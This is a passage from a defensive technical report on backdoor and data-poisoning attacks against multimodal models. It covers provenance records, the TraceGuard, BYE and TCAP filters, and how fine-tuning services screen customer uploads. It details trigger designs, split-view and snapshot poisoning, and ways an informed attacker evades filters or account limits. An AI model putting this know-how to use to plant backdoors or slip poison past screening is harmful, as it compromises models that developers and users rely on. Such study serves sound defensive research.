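The paper calls these performance results preliminary and tests no multimodal model. It supports its security claims by explaining how each part should stop an attack, and reports no attempts to tamper with a running system. The prototype's hardware protection is incomplete for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, and the paper leaves support for training across several machines to future work. The design assumes that the operators of the log and the verification service are honest.

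Hashing large files is also slow. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds with ordinary sequential methods. Newer models are often much larger, and a developer worried about insiders would want to check the files before every use. Gan and Ghodsi moved the work to GPUs, which can hash many parts of a file at once. This made checks up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets than their CPU baseline.

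The system also attaches a hash to each sample. Hashing each sample suits fine-tuning because developers usually mix and shuffle data from several suppliers. One batch may then contain samples from all of them, and a single hash for each delivery would not be enough to check it.

### A record for one fine-tuning run

The invented record below describes a developer's fourteenth fine-tuning run. Its fields follow Atlas and the agencies' advice, and the hashes are shortened.

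| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 14, on 12 May, 09:10 to 17:45 |
| Starting model | Hash 5c1e…, which matches the official release |
| Training data | Dataset version 7, 20,000 samples, top hash 9b42… |
| Earlier record | Hash d07a… of the signed record for building version 7 |
| Operation | Supervised fine-tuning, with code version, settings and sample order |
| Computing environment | Signed hardware report on the software that ran |
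| Result | Model 14, hash e83f… |
| Signature | Made with the attestation client's key |
| Log position, added after signing | 20,731 |

The sample order is worth recording because Souly and colleagues found that it can affect whether a backdoor forms. The dataset's top hash comes from a Merkle tree with one entry for each sample. Each entry lists the hashes of the image, question and answer, the supplier and account that provided them, and every later edit. If the developer corrects one answer, its software recomputes only about 15 of the roughly 20,000 combined hashes to get the new top hash.

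Suppose a user reports that model 14 refuses to answer when a picture contains a small patterned square. The developer searches its stored images and finds the square in 90 samples, all from account 512 at one supplier. Its records list all 120 samples from this account, the first of which was added in version 6 of the data. The developer should treat the other 30 as suspect too, since they may contain a trigger that nobody has noticed.

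The training records show that models 12, 13 and 14 used version 6 or 7. The developer can withdraw all three and return to model 11, which it trained on version 5. It can then remove the account's 120 samples to make version 8 and fine-tune the official starting model again on that version. Continuing from model 14 would be quicker, but the backdoor might survive.

With a single hash for version 7, the developer could prove that nobody had changed the dataset since training, but not who supplied the samples with the square. They might then have to discard the supplier's whole delivery, or even the whole version.

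The developer can also prove that it removed only the suspect samples. Gan and Ghodsi implemented a kind of hash that software can add and subtract. If S is the full dataset and A is the set of samples from account 512, then

hash(S without A) = hash(S) − hash(A)

An auditor can use these three values to check that version 8 is version 7 with those samples removed, as long as each sample keeps the same identifier in both versions.

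A developer can roll back only if it has kept a clean earlier model. If account 512 had contributed from the start, every fine-tuned version would be suspect, and the developer would have to return to the starting model. A developer that erases a photograph also loses the ability to search it for a trigger, even if it keeps the photograph's hash and place in the record.

### Poisoned data with a valid signature

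A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key to approve the data and that the data hasn't changed since, but not that the data was harmless. If an annotator writes 100 poisoned answers and the supplier signs the delivery, all later hash and signature checks will pass. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before the source published the data.

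It therefore matters when a curator records the hash. The makers of COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect the dataset. Carlini and colleagues found that, on the day of its release, an attacker could buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. If the makers had downloaded the images again that day to hash them, they could have recorded an attacker's picture as the original. Hashes added to an old dataset carry the same risk unless the publisher computes them from files saved during the original collection.

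The problem can also occur without a change of ownership, as it can with Wikipedia. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of all its articles, which many developers use for training. It processes the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit one shortly before it is copied. The edit stays in the published file even if a volunteer reverses it on the site minutes later, and the file's hash will still be correct. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could affect 6.5% of English articles in this way, though their estimate ignores Wikipedia's limits on edits and its power to block accounts.

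One proposed remedy is to delay publication so that editors have time to find bad changes. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would increase the share of vandalism reversed before publication from an estimated 50% to 90%. The delay helps only if someone can recognise the damage, and a faint trigger in an image could look harmless to every reviewer.

A thief can also sign poisoned data with someone else's identity. Sigstore ties signatures to login accounts, so stolen credentials of the kind the Mercor attackers sought might be enough to do this. A public log gives the account's owner a chance to notice signatures they didn't make. Once the time of the theft is known, buyers can use the log to identify which deliveries to examine again. Finding poison that was already in the data when it was signed requires examining the samples themselves.

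## Filtering an image-text dataset before training

A developer can run an automatic filter over a dataset's samples and train only on those that pass. Some filters need a model trained on the suspect data, but the ones below need only public models and can run before any training starts.

### Filters that check one sample at a time

CLIP-score filtering is the simplest method. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the text describes the image. A developer computes the cosine similarity of the two lists for each image-text pair and discards the lowest-scoring pairs. This mainly removes pairs with bad captions, but it also catches crude poison, such as a photograph of a dog captioned as a car.

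*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checks labelled photographs more thoroughly. If a photograph is labelled "airplane", ChatGPT writes questions to test that label, such as whether the object can fly. A multimodal model answers them from the image, and VDC removes the sample if fewer than half of the answers fit the label. Across six backdoor attacks, VDC caught an average of 99.9% of poisoned samples on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, two sets of labelled photographs. It wrongly flagged 2.75% and 1.55% of clean samples, respectively.

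Every poisoned image in those tests had a wrong label, which is what VDC is designed to detect. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that VDC doesn't suit attacks that leave the label correct. Many newer attacks on multimodal models also pair each image with plausible text, so a filter that checks one pair at a time may miss them.

### Why poisoned samples have to work together

*TraceGuard*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Australian science agency CSIRO, looks for relationships between samples. A few hundred poisoned samples can change a model that also trains on 100,000 clean ones only if they push it in the same direction. The team argues that an attacker can disguise each sample but can't remove this joint influence without weakening the attack.

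Let J measure how strongly the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour. The team approximates the change in J caused by the poison as

ΔJ = R + ε Σ_z I(z)

where ε is the poison rate and z is a pattern that poisoned samples share, such as a trigger or a repeated link between two concepts. I(z) is the share of poisoned samples with that pattern multiplied by their average effect on J. R covers interactions between samples and the error in the approximation.

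The attack succeeds if ΔJ reaches some threshold κ. If R is too small to reach it alone, at least one of the m patterns must satisfy

I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε m)

So a successful attack needs a pattern that is common among the poisoned samples, has a strong effect on training, or both.

An attacker can weaken this constraint by using many patterns, which keeps the influence of each one low because m is in the denominator. The developer also can't calculate I(z) before training, since they don't know which samples are poisoned. TraceGuard therefore relies on indirect signs of shared influence, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that these signs will be visible.

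### Six features of a sample

TraceGuard uses CLIP to compare every sample with similar samples in the dataset. The first feature, neighbour support from image to text, is

S(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ cos(tᵢ, tⱼ)

where tᵢ is CLIP's list of numbers for the text of sample i, and j runs over the k samples with the most similar images. The team set k to 10. Suppose a kitchen photograph comes with a planted refusal, while the ten most similar photographs come with answers about kettles and tables. If the refusal has an average similarity of 0.3 to those answers and an ordinary kitchen answer has 0.7, the refusal looks suspicious. The second feature works in reverse, starting from the ten most similar texts and comparing their images.

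The team tested whether the features track an attack's strength by making weaker versions of five attacks with the same share of poisoned samples. The weakest versions succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the strongest 70% to 100%. For most attacks, the poisoned samples looked less like clean data as the attack became stronger.

The table shows how many of the strongest versions' poisoned samples each feature caught when its threshold also flagged 5% of clean samples.

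| Feature | What it measures | Recall on the easiest attack | Recall on the hardest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour support, image to text | How well the text fits the texts of similar images | 35% | 0% |
| Neighbour support, text to image | How well the image fits the images of similar texts | 80% | 4% |
| Neighbour disagreement | Whether following image neighbours and then text neighbours leads to different samples than the reverse order | 90% | 9% |
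| Image-text support gap | How much closer a sample is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other | 70% | 0% |
| Text-span frequency | How common the sample's most repeated short phrase is in the dataset | 100% | 0% |
| Text-span erasure gain | How much better the text fits those of similar images after the removal of one phrase | 72% | 4% |

The CLIP score caught at most 13% of the poison in any of the five attacks. Each of the six features missed nearly all the poison in at least one attack, so a developer who doesn't know which attack was used can't rely on a single feature.

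### Choosing how much to remove

The features use different scales, so TraceGuard converts them into ranks and combines these into five rankings of the whole dataset. It then counts how many of the five rankings each sample is in the top 10% of. A clean but unusual photograph might rank highly in one, while a poisoned sample is more likely to rank highly in several.

The method chooses the ranking whose top samples agree best with the other rankings, and then decides where to cut it. It tries cut-offs from 1% to 70% of the dataset. For each one, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average count among samples above the cut-off minus the average among the rest. It considers only cut-offs where c is at least 1, and chooses the share p that maximises

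p · (c − 2)

Suppose c is 3.4 at a cut-off of 5%, 3.0 at 10% and 2.2 at 20%. The scores are then 0.07, 0.10 and 0.04, so TraceGuard uses the 10% cut-off. A larger cut-off scores higher only if the samples it adds also place high in several rankings.

TraceGuard then checks whether another group fits better. It looks for phrases that are common among the selected samples but rare in the dataset, and collects every sample that contains one. It also looks for a small group at the top of a ranking, followed by a sharp drop in the underlying feature values. If any of these groups meets the method's conditions, TraceGuard removes the one with the highest contrast instead of the original selection.

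For MP-Nav, an attack that teaches a model to confuse two concepts, this last step increased recall from 5% to 100% and lowered the false-positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

### Results on 19 attacks

The team tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations. Eight target image-text pretraining or retrieval, nine target the fine-tuning of models that generate text, and two target image encoders.

| Filter | Mean recall, all 19 | Mean false-positive rate, all 19 | Mean recall, nine fine-tuning attacks | Mean false-positive rate, nine fine-tuning attacks |
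|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 36.5% | 4.6% | 16.1% | 4.6% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% | 22.7% | 15.3% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% | 97.9% | 6.3% |

VDC did much worse in the TraceGuard team's tests than in its original tests, and found none of MP-Nav's poisoned samples. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because Zhu and colleagues designed VDC for images with short labels, and the TraceGuard team also applied it to captions and instructions.

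Models trained on the filtered data had an attack metric (usually the attack success rate) of at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17. Against BadCLIP++, one of the pretraining attacks, removing the same number of samples at random left an average success rate of 88.8% over three training runs, compared with 4.2% for TraceGuard.

Filtering sometimes lowered ordinary performance too. With TraceGuard, it dropped by 14.2 percentage points on the MP-Nav attack. RobustIT, the training-time defence discussed earlier, suppressed this attack about equally well but lowered performance by 36.8 points. When the team removed only MP-Nav's poisoned samples, performance fell by a similar amount to TraceGuard's loss, which suggests that mistakenly removing clean samples didn't cause that loss.

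Filtering is faster than checking samples by hand. The main steps took 30 to 60 minutes on datasets of about 100,000 samples, and three to four hours on nearly 600,000.

These results are strong, but they come from the team that designed the method, and most of the figures describe a single training run. Results can vary a lot between runs. After filtering, TokenSwap, an attack that swaps the roles of objects in captions, still succeeded in 39.2% of cases in the main comparison but only 6.3% in a separate test. The team plans to release its code once the paper is accepted, so other groups can't easily check the results yet.

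### When removing 91% is not enough

TraceGuard did not weaken one pretraining attack, presented by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *ToxicTextCLIP*. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned samples, but the attack success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%.

To find out why, the team trained models on several versions of the dataset.

| Samples removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
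| All poisoned samples | 1.6% |
| Only the poisoned samples TraceGuard found | 79.0% |
| Everything TraceGuard flagged, including clean samples | 91.7% |
| Clean samples chosen at random | 94.4% |

The poisoned samples that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack. Removing clean data may have strengthened it, but each result comes from a single run and the differences between the high values could be due to chance.

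In the main comparison, CLIP-score filtering removed 93.7% of the poisoned samples and cut the attack success rate by 46 percentage points, while VDC removed 93.8% and had almost no effect on the success rate. The attack's success seems to depend on which poisoned samples remain, as well as how many.

*TraceGuard* and *ToxicTextCLIP* report conflicting results on whether RoCLIP can stop this attack. RoCLIP is a training-time defence that matches images with similar texts from a pool instead of always using their own captions. In *TraceGuard*'s tests, it almost eliminated the attack but lowered ordinary performance by 17.8 points. *ToxicTextCLIP* reports that the attack bypasses RoCLIP. Different training settings may explain the difference, but developers shouldn't rely on RoCLIP without testing it on their own model.

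Buyers of filtered data therefore need more than a supplier's recall figure. The supplier should also plant known attacks in a test copy of the dataset, filter it, train a model on what remains, and report how often the attacks still work.

### Where detection breaks down

TraceGuard can miss small amounts of poison. In a test that varied the poison rate of the BadCLIP++ attack, the filter removed 10% of each dataset but missed every poisoned sample at all four non-zero rates below 5%. In the main comparison, however, it caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison at a rate of only about 0.3%. The poison-rate test used newly drawn samples, so the filter's success may depend heavily on which clean samples surround the poison.

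Poisoned data can be harder to find when there is more of it. For an attack that uses an ordinary visual concept as its trigger, recall fell from 100% at a poison rate of 10% to 3.4% at 20%.

The choice of image and text encoders matters just as much. TraceGuard's main results use one version of CLIP. With four other encoder pairs, average recall over the 19 attacks fell from 98.4% to between 28% and 72%. I suspect TraceGuard's fixed settings happen to suit the default encoders. A developer could run the filter with several encoders and remove everything that any of them flags, but this would also discard more clean data.

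When a dataset contains several attacks, one can keep a filter from detecting another. In a dataset of 100,000 samples, 600 of them poisoned by four attacks, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poison from three of the attacks but almost none from BadCLIP++. When the dataset contained only BadCLIP++ and a visible-patch attack, TraceGuard caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison but missed 95% of the visible-patch poison.

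The team also simulated an attacker who knows how the filter works and adjusts the images, the wording or both. One adjustment to BadCLIP++ reduced the filter's recall to 1%, but the adjusted attack worked in only 8% of cases even without a filter. This fits the theory that hiding the shared influence weakens the attack.

The retrieval attack Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample. One adjustment to the attack reduced the filter's recall from 100% to 12.7%. Without filtering, the adjusted attack succeeded 33.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the original. With filtering, it still succeeded 16.5% of the time. These figures varied a lot between training runs, but they show that an informed attacker can sometimes avoid detection with little loss of effectiveness.

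### Half the removals may be mistakes

Suppose a developer has 100,000 samples, of which 5,000 are poisoned. A filter with TraceGuard's mean rates would remove 98.4% of the poisoned samples, or 4,920, and leave 80. It would also remove 5.4% of the 95,000 clean samples, or 5,130. Just over half of the 10,050 samples removed would be clean.

The proportion gets worse as poison becomes rarer, because the number of clean samples removed hardly changes.

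| Poisoned samples in 100,000 | Poisoned samples removed | Poisoned samples left | Clean samples removed | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,920 | 80 | 5,130 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 984 | 16 | 5,346 | 84% |
| 100 | 98 | 2 | 5,395 | 98% |

The lower rows are probably optimistic because they are based on 98.4% recall at every poison rate. Even the 80 poisoned samples left in the first row could be enough to implant a text trigger, since 50 to 90 were enough in the GPT-3.5-turbo tests. Later defences may therefore still need to handle a working backdoor.

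On unpoisoned data, TraceGuard mistakenly removed 5% to 10% of three single-source datasets and 20% of a mixture. The method cannot leave a dataset untouched, because it starts from the smallest cut-off, 1%, when no cut-off has enough contrast. A developer can therefore infer almost nothing about whether an attack took place from a 5% removal.

### The cost of human review

A developer could have people review the flagged samples and restore the good ones. TraceGuard gives no cost for this, so these estimates use assumed review times and wages. At one minute per sample and $20 an hour, checking 10,050 samples would take about 168 hours and cost $3,350. For medical images or other specialist data, three minutes per sample at $60 an hour would bring the total to about $30,000.

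Review becomes much harder for large collections. A filter with a 5.4% false-positive rate would flag about 1.3 million clean samples in a dataset the size of FineVision, which has 24.3 million samples. Checking them at one minute each would take nearly 22,000 hours and cost about $440,000. At the 20% false-positive rate seen on mixed data, the cost would be about $1.6 million.

Reviewers can also restore poisoned samples by mistake. In the example above, restoring 2% of the 4,920 that were flagged would raise the number of poisoned samples left in the training data from 80 to 178. The error rate could easily be higher, because many of these attacks use image-text pairs that look normal. I would therefore restore a flagged sample only if there were another reason to trust it, such as a reliable source.

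Provenance records could make review faster. The developer can group flagged samples by account or supplier and begin with any group that has an unusually high share of flags, instead of reading every flagged sample. Reviewing 20 samples from each of 50 suspicious accounts would take less than 17 hours at one minute per sample. The reviewer could also compare samples from the same account, which might reveal a repeated phrase or pattern that can't be seen in a single sample.

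### Legitimate data at risk

A high share of flagged samples doesn't prove that a source is dishonest. In the poison-free mixture, which had equal numbers of samples from four sources, TraceGuard removed 41% of those from CC3M, a set of captioned web images, but only 6% to 7% of those from two parts of COCO. It removed just 5% of CC3M's samples when filtering that source alone. The filter evaluates each sample relative to the rest of the dataset, so a source can lose far more data simply because a developer merges it with others, as often happens in fine-tuning collections.

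TraceGuard may be especially likely to flag clean specialist material as poisoned. Its highest false-positive rate across the 19 attack configurations was 16.2%, on a combination of COCO photographs and chest X-rays. The published figure doesn't separate the two, so it is unclear whether the X-rays were wrongly flagged more often. But medical reports often repeat stock phrases, and repetition is one of the signs of poisoning that TraceGuard is designed to detect.

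*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) provides better evidence of which groups CLIP-score filtering excludes. It examined the filter's effects on web data from DataComp, a benchmark for building image-text datasets. The filter excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and was more likely to keep data related to Western countries. Some of these groups were underrepresented before filtering. TraceGuard also relies on CLIP and could have similar effects, but its team measured losses only by dataset, not by who or what the images show.

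Before deleting anything, a developer should compare removal rates across sources, languages and subjects. If the filter discards 40% of one hospital's scans and 5% of another's, someone who knows the data should look at both sets. *TraceGuard* warns against treating a removal as proof of malicious intent, which matters if a supplier could lose a contract because of the removals.

### Poisoning that filters miss

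In the text-only study *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that their poisoning attack survived eleven data-level defences, except that one defence stopped one of the attack's four versions. Every training sample was poisoned in most of their experiments, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred poisoned samples could do the same. The result still matters to a developer who gets a whole dataset from one supplier or generates it with another model.

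Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything. They conclude that developers should combine provenance with audits of the dataset as a whole and of the trained model. Provenance can help even when the samples look harmless, because a developer can refuse or quarantine data from an untrusted source without finding the poison in it.

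## Screening customers' data at fine-tuning services

Customers of a fine-tuning service upload image-text samples. The provider trains a version of a closed model on them and runs that version on its own computers. Because the provider controls the training run, it can measure how the model reacts to each sample.

### Malicious and honest customers

A malicious customer knows the data is poisoned. They may want to get a model past the provider's safety tests, or to harm the people who will use it.

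An honest customer can upload the same poisoned samples after downloading a tampered copy of a public dataset. The provider can tell the customer which samples look suspicious and compare the upload's hashes with those of the official release. The customer can then get a clean copy and try again.

If a provider showed a malicious customer which samples its filter caught, the customer could adjust the data until it passed. To guard against this, the provider needs to limit repeated attempts, test the finished model and have the power to close accounts.

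A provider can rarely tell from a single upload whether the customer poisoned the data or is a victim. If several unrelated customers upload the same altered copy of a public dataset, they are probably victims. If the poison appears only in one customer's own material, the provider has more reason to investigate the account. A provider could give established customers a full list of flagged samples and tell new customers only which part of the upload failed.

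### How BYE finds concentrated attention

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Believe Your Eyes (BYE), a filter designed for fine-tuning services. BYE first fine-tunes the model on the whole upload, including any poison. It then runs every training sample through the fine-tuned model and records how much attention each piece of the image receives as the model begins its answer.

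Like CleanSight and PurMM, BYE relies on the attention that a trigger draws. It measures how concentrated the attention is with entropy, calculated separately for each layer of the model:

H = − Σₜ aₜ log aₜ

Here aₜ is the share of the image attention that goes to piece t. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 pieces. If it attends to all of them equally, the entropy is log 576, or about 6.4. If it attends equally to only the four pieces that contain a small square, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.4.

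Only some layers show a clear difference. For each layer, BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the samples and calculates how far apart they are:

separation = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The μs are the averages of the two curves and the σs are their standard deviations. BYE keeps layers with a separation of at least 2. For example, if the averages are 5.5 and 3.5 and both standard deviations are 0.6, the separation is about 2.4 and BYE keeps the layer. If both standard deviations are 1.0, the separation is about 1.4 and BYE ignores the layer.

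BYE then averages each sample's entropy over the chosen layers, fits two bell curves to these averages and removes the samples in the lower-entropy group. The provider fine-tunes the model again on the rest.

Rong and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on four datasets, each with 6,218 to 10,000 training samples. They poisoned 10% of the samples in each dataset by adding a small black square to the image and setting the answer to "Backdoor Attack!". The false-positive rates below are calculated from the paper's precision figures (the share of removed samples that were poisoned). The clean-task score is CIDEr for captions and accuracy for the other tasks.

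| Model and task | Recall | False-positive rate | Attack success, unfiltered | Attack success, filtered | Clean-task score, unfiltered | Clean-task score, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, science questions | 94.7% | 0.1% | 97.3% | 0.05% | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| LLaVA, diagrams | 86.4% | 0.01% | 87.9% | 0% | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA, captions | 80.3% | 0.4% | 82.8% | 1.4% | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| LLaVA, satellite images | 99.4% | 0.02% | 99.9% | 0% | 72.0 | 72.8 |
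| InternVL, science questions | 97.9% | 0.9% | 97.1% | 9.0% | 91.5 | 92.1 |
| InternVL, diagrams | 91.0% | 0.1% | 92.1% | 6.9% | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| InternVL, captions | 82.0% | 0.4% | 76.6% | 12.4% | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| InternVL, satellite images | 99.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 7.2% | 65.2 | 66.1 |

BYE removed very little clean data and hardly changed ordinary performance. But its recall is a poor guide to how well the backdoor was removed. On LLaVA's captions, BYE missed about 197 poisoned samples, yet the attack almost stopped working. This fits *BackdoorVLM*, where 200 samples with an image patch failed to plant a backdoor in LLaVA. On InternVL's satellite images, BYE missed only about two samples, and the attack still worked 7.2% of the time. The BYE paper doesn't explain why. A provider that finds a trigger in the removed samples should therefore test the retrained model on new images with that trigger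 added.

The team also tried to weaken the signal by placing several patches in each image of LLaVA's science questions. In the harder version, recall fell to 88.6% and attack success after filtering was 1.2%. The filter also made more mistakes, and 21% of the samples it removed were clean.

### How TCAP widens the search

BYE depends on the trigger being small. If a faint pattern covers the whole image, the model may need to attend to all of it to recognise the trigger, so the attention entropy can stay high. A trigger in the question may leave no unusual pattern in the image attention.

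*TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) measures how the model divides its attention among the system instructions, the image and the user's question. The system instructions include the provider's standing directions and the markers that separate one speaker's text from another's.

Each layer has many attention heads, which distribute attention in different ways. When a trigger is present, a few heads in the later layers shift their attention sharply, some from the system instructions to the image and others in the opposite direction. For example, a head that normally gives 40% of its attention to the system instructions might give them 5% or 90%.

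TCAP also begins by fine-tuning on the whole upload and running every sample through the model. It looks at attention to the system instructions because these are the same for every sample. For each head, it fits between one and five bell curves to the results and divides them into a main group and a small, possibly poisoned group. It then scores how well the head separates the two:

separation score = 1 / (overlap + ε)

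The overlap is the area that the two groups' curves share, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. TCAP selects the ten highest-scoring heads from the last eight layers. Each head votes on every sample, and a statistical method weights the votes by each head's estimated reliability. TCAP removes a sample if the estimated probability that it is poisoned exceeds 50%.

The team tested three newer or similar models and ran BYE for comparison. The table gives recall on science questions at a 10% poison rate.

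| Trigger | BYE, InternVL2.5 | BYE, LLaVA-NeXT | BYE, Qwen3-VL | TCAP, InternVL2.5 | TCAP, LLaVA-NeXT | TCAP, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, a visible patch | 96% | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Blend, a faint overlaid image | 0% | 14% | 54% | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| SIG, faint waves | 12% | 8% | 34% | 85% | 82% | 78% |
| WaNet, slight warping | 5% | 44% | 60% | 99% | 70% | 90% |
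| FTrojan, altered fine texture | 8% | 10% | 60% | 81% | 89% | 78% |

Between 87% and 100% of the samples that TCAP removed were poisoned. BYE's apparent success with the patch on Qwen3-VL is misleading, because only 14.5% of the samples it removed were poisoned and it would have discarded about 65% of the clean data.

The failure on visible patches matters most because BYE was designed for them. BYE worked on InternVL2.5 in both teams' tests, which suggests that the TCAP team ran it correctly. The newer models may not concentrate their attention on a patch in the same way. Providers should therefore retest a filter whenever they change the model they offer.

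For the Blend attack, the team also retrained all three models on five filtered datasets. After filtering with TCAP, the attack success rate was 15.6% for Qwen3-VL on science questions and at most 6.2% in the other 14 model-dataset combinations. The clean-task score fell by 4.2 points for InternVL2.5 on captions and by no more than 0.6 points elsewhere. Filtering with BYE sometimes made results much worse. On two datasets, LLaVA-NeXT had an attack success rate of 100% and a clean-task score of zero because BYE had discarded clean samples and kept poisoned ones.

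TCAP also handled text triggers. When the trigger was "Hello!" at the start of a question, attack success fell to zero on all three models. A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to stop and still worked 23.9% of the time on InternVL2.5.

### Small amounts of poison and clean uploads

The tests used far more poisoned samples than an attacker may need. The lowest poisoning rate in the TCAP tests was 5%, or about 311 of 6,218 samples. At that rate, TCAP found all the samples poisoned with a visible patch but missed about 55 of those poisoned with faint waves. The GPT-3.5-turbo attacks needed only 50 to 90 samples, less than 1% of a 10,000-sample upload. A group that small may not form a separate curve for either filter to find.

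TCAP's detection rate also depends on how many heads it uses. With ten heads, it found 82% of the samples with faint waves in LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 55% with eight heads and only 1% with six. These comparisons used attacks that also appear in the main results. A provider facing an unknown attack can't tune the number of heads this way.

Most customers presumably upload clean data, but neither team reports a test on an upload without poison. BYE can leave such an upload unchanged if no layer shows enough separation. TCAP has no minimum score and always selects ten heads, so it may be more likely to remove clean samples.

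### What the provider needs

Both filters need the customer's samples, the fine-tuned weights and the model's internal attention values. A customer of a closed model can't run them because the service returns only answers. TraceGuard needs only public models and can run before the upload.

The provider has to keep the samples until any second training run ends, and shouldn't release the model before then. For BYE, it only needs to store one entropy value per layer for each sample, rather than full attention maps.

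Rong and colleagues used four consumer graphics processors but give no running time. As a rough estimate, one pass of training usually takes about three times as much computation as one pass of reading the data. If reading the data once takes one unit, three passes of training take nine. Screening adds one unit to read every sample and about eight to retrain on 90% of the data, which roughly doubles the computation. If the filter removes nothing, no retraining is needed and screening adds only about 11%.

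OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) lists a price of $25 per million training tokens, and a low-detail image counts as 85 tokens. Assuming another 65 tokens of text per sample, three passes over 10,000 samples would cost about $113, and retraining on 90% of them would cost about $101. Larger images would cost more, but at this scale the delay may bother customers more than the cost.

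### Checking datasets and accounts

Using text models, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking samples one at a time can't reliably stop harmful fine-tuning, because every sample can be harmless on its own. Providers must therefore also examine whole datasets and accounts.

Ninety identical refusals in a dataset of kitchen photographs are more suspicious than one, which may be a labelling mistake. BYE and TCAP compare samples within an upload. A provider can also compare uploads over time to find a customer who keeps resubmitting a rejected dataset with small changes, or several accounts that send the same unusual samples.

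Repeated attempts help an attacker here too. If a filter stops 90% of poisoned uploads, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, and may do better by learning from each rejection. A limit on attempts, like a cap on contributors, works only if new accounts are hard to open.

An identity check on a new customer could cover the company's registration, its web domain and the person who manages the account. This would discourage some attackers and help the provider recognize a rejected customer who tries again, but it wouldn't catch a poisoned dataset uploaded by an honest customer. An attacker could also take over a verified account, so the provider should ask for confirmation when an account uploads a kind of data it hasn't uploaded before.

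### What providers publish

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI stopped new jobs for organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

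Microsoft extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for current customers of its Foundry platform, and said it would be the only company offering the service from April 2026. OpenAI's guide still lists GPT-4o for its remaining customers. The software company Tessl reported in May 2026 that Google still offered managed fine-tuning for Gemini and Amazon for Claude. Tessl's report covers fine-tuning in general and doesn't show whether customers can use images.

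The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe look for banned content. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* guide, the company scans images before training and excludes those that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. Microsoft also skips training images with people, faces or CAPTCHAs. A poisoned example, such as a kitchen photograph with a small patterned square and a false answer, breaks none of these rules.

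After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence and self-harm instructions, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. This can catch a model that has become harmful in general, but it would miss a backdoor unless the test happened to include the trigger. OpenAI's guide describes no test for backdoors. The test would also miss a backdoor that makes a model call red kettles blue, because that error falls outside all 13 categories.

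OpenAI allows up to 50,000 image examples in a training file, so 90 poisoned samples could make up as little as 0.18% of an upload. Customers can also supply web addresses instead of image files, which could bring back the split-view problem unless the provider screens and trains on the same stored copy.

Content checks can reject a lot of legitimate data. Hassan K (2025), a Microsoft customer with engineering documents and pictures of equipment, reported that a job failed because the service had skipped more than 200 examples. The service had classified 131 images as CAPTCHAs and 889 files as not being images. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, another customer said the service had skipped 1,730 of 9,443 examples, although almost all the pictures showed plants. These individual complaints can't show how often such errors happen.

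Hassan K also wrote that Microsoft had told conference attendees to contact support if they needed checks disabled. Such exceptions make sense for a customer whose drawings resemble CAPTCHAs. But a provider that also screens for backdoors should keep that screening on when it disables a content check.

Less public information is available about identity checks and data retention. OpenAI launched image fine-tuning for all developers on paid plans, but neither its announcement nor its guide mentions an identity check for fine-tuning or says how long OpenAI keeps uploaded images. In the announcement, OpenAI says that customers own their business data and that it won't train its own models on that data without permission. OpenAI has since closed the service to new organisations, which has incidentally made it harder for an attacker to start with a new account.

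### Inspecting confidential data

Customers may object that screening exposes their confidential data. A hospital's scans contain private patient information, and a manufacturer's drawings may reveal an unreleased product. If the provider keeps the data for later investigations, a thief could steal it, as happened at Mercor.

This objection is fairly weak for automatic screening, as long as the provider doesn't use the results for anything else. The provider has to process the samples to train the model anyway, and OpenAI already scans every image. BYE and TCAP add computation, but they don't require a person to look at the samples.

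Human review is more intrusive. A screen with a 5% false-positive rate would flag 500 scans for review in a clean upload of 10,000. The provider could let the hospital's staff review them, since they already have permission to see the scans and can judge them better. But a malicious customer could approve its own poisoned samples, so the provider could let new or suspicious customers choose between an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality and removal of every flagged sample.

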